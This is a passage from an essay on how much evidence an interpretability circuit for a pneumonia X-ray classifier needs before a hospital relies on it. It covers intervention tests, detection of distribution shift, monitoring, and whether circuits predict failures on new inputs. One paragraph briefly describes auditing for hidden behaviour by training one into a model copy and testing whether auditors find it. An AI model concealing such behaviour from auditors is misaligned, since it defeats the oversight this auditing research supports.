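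A stronger check is to predict what an intervention will do, then carry it out. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this with a model fine-tuned so that a task depends on far fewer edges. For the indirect object task, the researchers swapped the information that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry and predicted how the answer would change. The prediction was right for 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a comparable circuit from the original model and 64.5% in the whole original model. Swapping a random set of the same size gave the predicted answer only 3% of the time, and a deliberately false hypothesis never predicted the answer correctly. Without those two controls, the 93% would be much harder to interpret. The condensed circuit describes the condensed model, so a company would have to deploy that model to benefit from the circuit.

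The researchers ran that test on familiar kinds of sentence, though, and an intervention can have a different effect on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. When every attention head was forced to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, but accuracy on a new kind of string often changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. Similarly, if disabling some filters doesn't change a model's output on X-rays from Hospital A, those filters may still matter at Hospital B, so the intervention test has to include X-rays from Hospital B.

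### Noticing when the conditions change

After deployment, the hospital needs to detect inputs outside the tested conditions. Some are easy to catch because X-ray files normally record the patient's age and the scanner. Software can look for other changes by comparing recent images with a reference set.

This comparison takes time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested several detectors on aerial images from a new collection. They generally detected the shift more often in larger batches, which take longer to collect and process. At 100,000 X-rays a year, collecting a batch of 1,000 takes nearly four days.

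An alarm can also go off when nothing has gone wrong. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that input changes didn't always make a model perform worse, and that a measure of the model's confidence tracked its performance more directly.

Model components can help explain alarms about changed inputs. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) identified parts of an image model that respond to particular concepts, then used their activity to track changes by year in a set of car photographs. The activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars and 0.71 with the share of convertibles. A hospital could similarly detect that its recent X-rays include more children, as long as the components still respond to the same concepts.

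A more direct check is to run the circuit alongside the full model on every new X-ray and compare the scores. This requires a second run of the network but no diagnosis or reference set. At Hospital B, it would reveal a gap of 1.5 on the first patient. It wouldn't detect a change in the filters' role, because the scores could still match, so a hospital would want both kinds of monitoring.

Finally, a new version of the model needs new tests, although circuits sometimes survive retraining. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed five attention heads that continue repeated patterns in a small GPT-2 model. All five kept this role for 8,000 steps after training switched from one collection of web text to another. But the two collections are fairly similar, and the paper warns that a bigger change, such as a switch to code, could produce drift. Fine-tuning has substantially changed circuits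 in other models, so the company should assume that an old result no longer holds until it has repeated the test.

### The standard applied to Hospital B

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each test uses one X-ray per patient.

| Claim | Test | Passing result | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit matches the model for adults | Compare scores on 2,995 adults at Hospital B, using Hospital A's averages for the ablation | No gap above 0.5 | Seven or more gaps above 0.5 |
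| The circuit matches the model for children | The same test on 2,995 children | No gap above 0.5 | Seven or more gaps above 0.5 |
| The model ignores the stamp | Edit the stamp into 299 X-rays | No score changes by more than 0.5 | Scores typically change by about 1.5 |
| The lung filters drive the score | Predict each new score, then swap the filters' outputs between patients with and without pneumonia | 95% of predictions are within 0.5, and swapping random filters has little effect | Random filters have about the same effect |
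| Nothing else can replace the lung filters | Disable them | The model does no better than chance | The model still detects pneumonia |
| Staff will notice an unlisted scanner | Feed in X-rays from one | An alarm within a day | Gaps above 0.5 appear for days without an alarm |

The original lung circuit would fail the first test on every patient. The company could add the stamp filters to the circuit and change the claim to "the model uses the lungs and the stamp". The company would need new X-rays to test the revised version, since it had used the old ones to find the mistake.

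### Matching the evidence to the use

Most of this is unnecessary for explaining one past decision. The auditors can compare the circuit with the model on the disputed X-ray, using more than one type of ablation. They can also edit the cloudy patch out of the image to see whether the score falls. If it does, they have good evidence about that patient, regardless of how the circuit behaves on other images.

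The other uses need progressively more evidence. A repair depends mainly on the intervention tests, while a monitor needs the tests of matching and a working alarm. In an audit for hidden behaviour, it is hard to know whether the search would have found a behaviour that was there. One way to test this is to train a hidden behaviour into a copy of the model and have auditors look for it without being told what it is. If they find it, that is only moderate evidence that they would find one that arose by itself.

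Supporting deployment requires the evidence in every row of the table, because people will act on the explanation for patients nobody has examined yet. The acceptable failure rate depends on what else protects those patients. A limit of 0.1% may be stricter than necessary if a radiologist reads every X-ray independently, but too lenient if the hospital has stopped reading the X-rays that the model marks negative.

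### What must a circuit add to behavioural tests?

A hospital could spend the money for a circuit analysis on testing the model's diagnoses instead. To justify its cost in a deployment decision, a circuit should provide information about the model's behaviour on new inputs that ordinary tests don't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes predicting a system's behaviour as harder but more desirable than monitoring it.

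Accuracy on held-out data from the training hospitals, the obvious alternative test, can be badly misleading. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained on data with very different pneumonia rates between hospitals was more accurate at those hospitals than one trained on equal rates, but less accurate in Indiana. Selecting a network by held-out accuracy would therefore have led to the worse choice for use in Indiana.

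An experiment could establish whether circuits do better:

1. Researchers train about 50 pneumonia models on data from several hospitals, varying the architecture, the training method and the mix of patients.
2. One team receives the models' outputs on the old hospitals' data. A second team receives the same outputs plus the models' circuits, with the same time and budget.
3. Before anyone sees data from a new hospital, each team ranks the models by their expected accuracy there. When the X-rays arrive without diagnoses, each team also marks those it expects each model to get wrong.
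4. The researchers compare both sets of predictions with the results, then repeat the exercise at ten or more hospitals.

Repeating the test matters because 50 models at one hospital all face the same shift. If the second team doesn't do better than the first, circuits may still be scientifically interesting, but the hospital has little reason to pay for them.

The closest existing study uses ordinary images. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how consistent their circuits were. In one benchmark, PACS, the images are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each model on three of these styles, found a circuit for each class in each style, and measured how similar the circuits were. Their score is

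$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

where $c$ is the number of classes and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. A model scores well if it uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings, and different circuits for dogs and horses. The researchers then compared the ranking with accuracy on the fourth style.

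| Ranking method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The circuit score ranked models better than held-out accuracy did on all three benchmarks. It also ranked models well within a single architecture, so it wasn't only reflecting differences between architectures.

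This is encouraging, but a hospital should be cautious about it. With only one training style, the correlations fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, so a company with data from a single hospital would gain much less. A footnote gives a public repository as the source of the true accuracies, so it is unclear whether they belong to the same 48 trained models. The score compares circuits with each other without testing whether they match the model. It can help to choose a model, but not to identify the patients that model will misdiagnose. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using the score alongside conventional validation.

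Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment is a cleaner case, because held-out accuracy didn't help predict how the models would handle new kinds of strings. The models could fit the training data by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. All 270 models got at least 99% on familiar strings, but they gave different answers on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested. Models with an attention head that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. A few of the simplest models judged the new strings by their first symbol, which didn't show in their behavior on familiar strings.

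Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule were working against it, and removing their attention patterns made the models follow the rule more closely. A sign of how a model will behave therefore doesn't have to be part of the mechanism behind that behavior. Such a sign can still help predict failures, but it would mislead an engineer trying to repair them. Learning which signs are informative also requires a large population of models, and a company usually has only one model.

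In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted individual mistakes. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to decide whether a price fell within a given range. The researchers had located where the model stores its intermediate results. For each new prompt, they copied the stored result into several familiar prompts and checked whether the answers changed as that result implied. If they didn't, the model had probably failed to compute the result correctly, and its answer to the new prompt was likely to be wrong.

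When the researchers changed the currency format, this method distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence. A probe on the last word of the prompt fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627. The mechanism-based method did best in eight of ten tests under shift. Its lead was small where researchers only partly understood the mechanism, as on the MMLU exam with distracting text added (0.810 versus 0.770). Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered accuracy and built each test set so that half the answers were wrong, so the method might raise many false alarms in normal use, where mistakes are rarer.

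Two other results are less conclusive. In *Circuit Condensation*, small condensed circuits predicted the original model's errors with a median AUC of 0.894, against 0.645 for ordinary circuits of the same size, but the experiment didn't test distribution shift. For the maths competition, Štefánik and colleagues report early baselines of 58% for a probe on the model's activations and 69% for a classifier based on its confidence, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error are wide enough that the two baselines may not differ.

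None of these studies used medical images, and only Banerjee and colleagues compared circuits directly with held-out accuracy. There is now decent evidence that a model's internals can contain information about its behaviour on new inputs that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but nobody has yet shown that a hospital could use that information to avoid harm.

A circuit could also serve a more modest purpose by suggesting tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using what researchers learn about a model to design targeted tests on out-of-distribution inputs. Someone who notices filters that respond to the corner of an X-ray will think of editing the stamp there. The circuit doesn't have to be robust for this use, because the evidence comes from testing the model on the edited X-rays.

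### Objections

Nobody can list every way inputs might shift, so a claim that a circuit is robust should cover only the shifts that were listed. An engineer who rates a bridge for 40 tonnes hasn't predicted every lorry, but drivers know when they are over the limit. Listing the shifts helps less when users can't see whether conditions have changed, and it gives little protection against attackers, who will look for whatever the list omits. A circuit that has to withstand deliberate attacks needs tests by people trying to break it, and even those offer no guarantee.

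The thresholds are arbitrary in that the 95% confidence level is a convention and 0.5 is a judgement, but the hospital can work out what a threshold would mean in practice. A failure rate of 0.1% means about 100 misleading explanations among 100,000 X-rays a year, and doctors can discuss whether that is tolerable given their other checks. Other kinds of engineering also use conventional safety margins. To prevent abuse, publishing the threshold before the test matters more than finding a perfect one.

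Running a circuit and a model on a few thousand X-rays takes little compute, but collecting thousands of X-rays from each small group of patients is expensive, and so is designing good interventions. For a rare disease, 2,995 independent cases may not exist. Without that evidence, the company can't justify the stronger claim. It can make a weaker one, such as a failure rate below 5% after 59 cases without a failure, or stop relying on the circuit and spend the money on behavioural tests.

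Detectors of unusual inputs also fail, so the company should test them on shifts they weren't built for and publish how many they miss. Comparing the circuit's scores with the model's on every input catches some of the shifts the detectors miss, because it measures the mismatch directly, whatever caused it. Both checks can still miss changes that alter what the components respond to but leave the scores matching. To catch those, someone has to repeat the intervention tests on recent X-rays from time to time, and the hospital should decide how often before it starts relying on the explanation.
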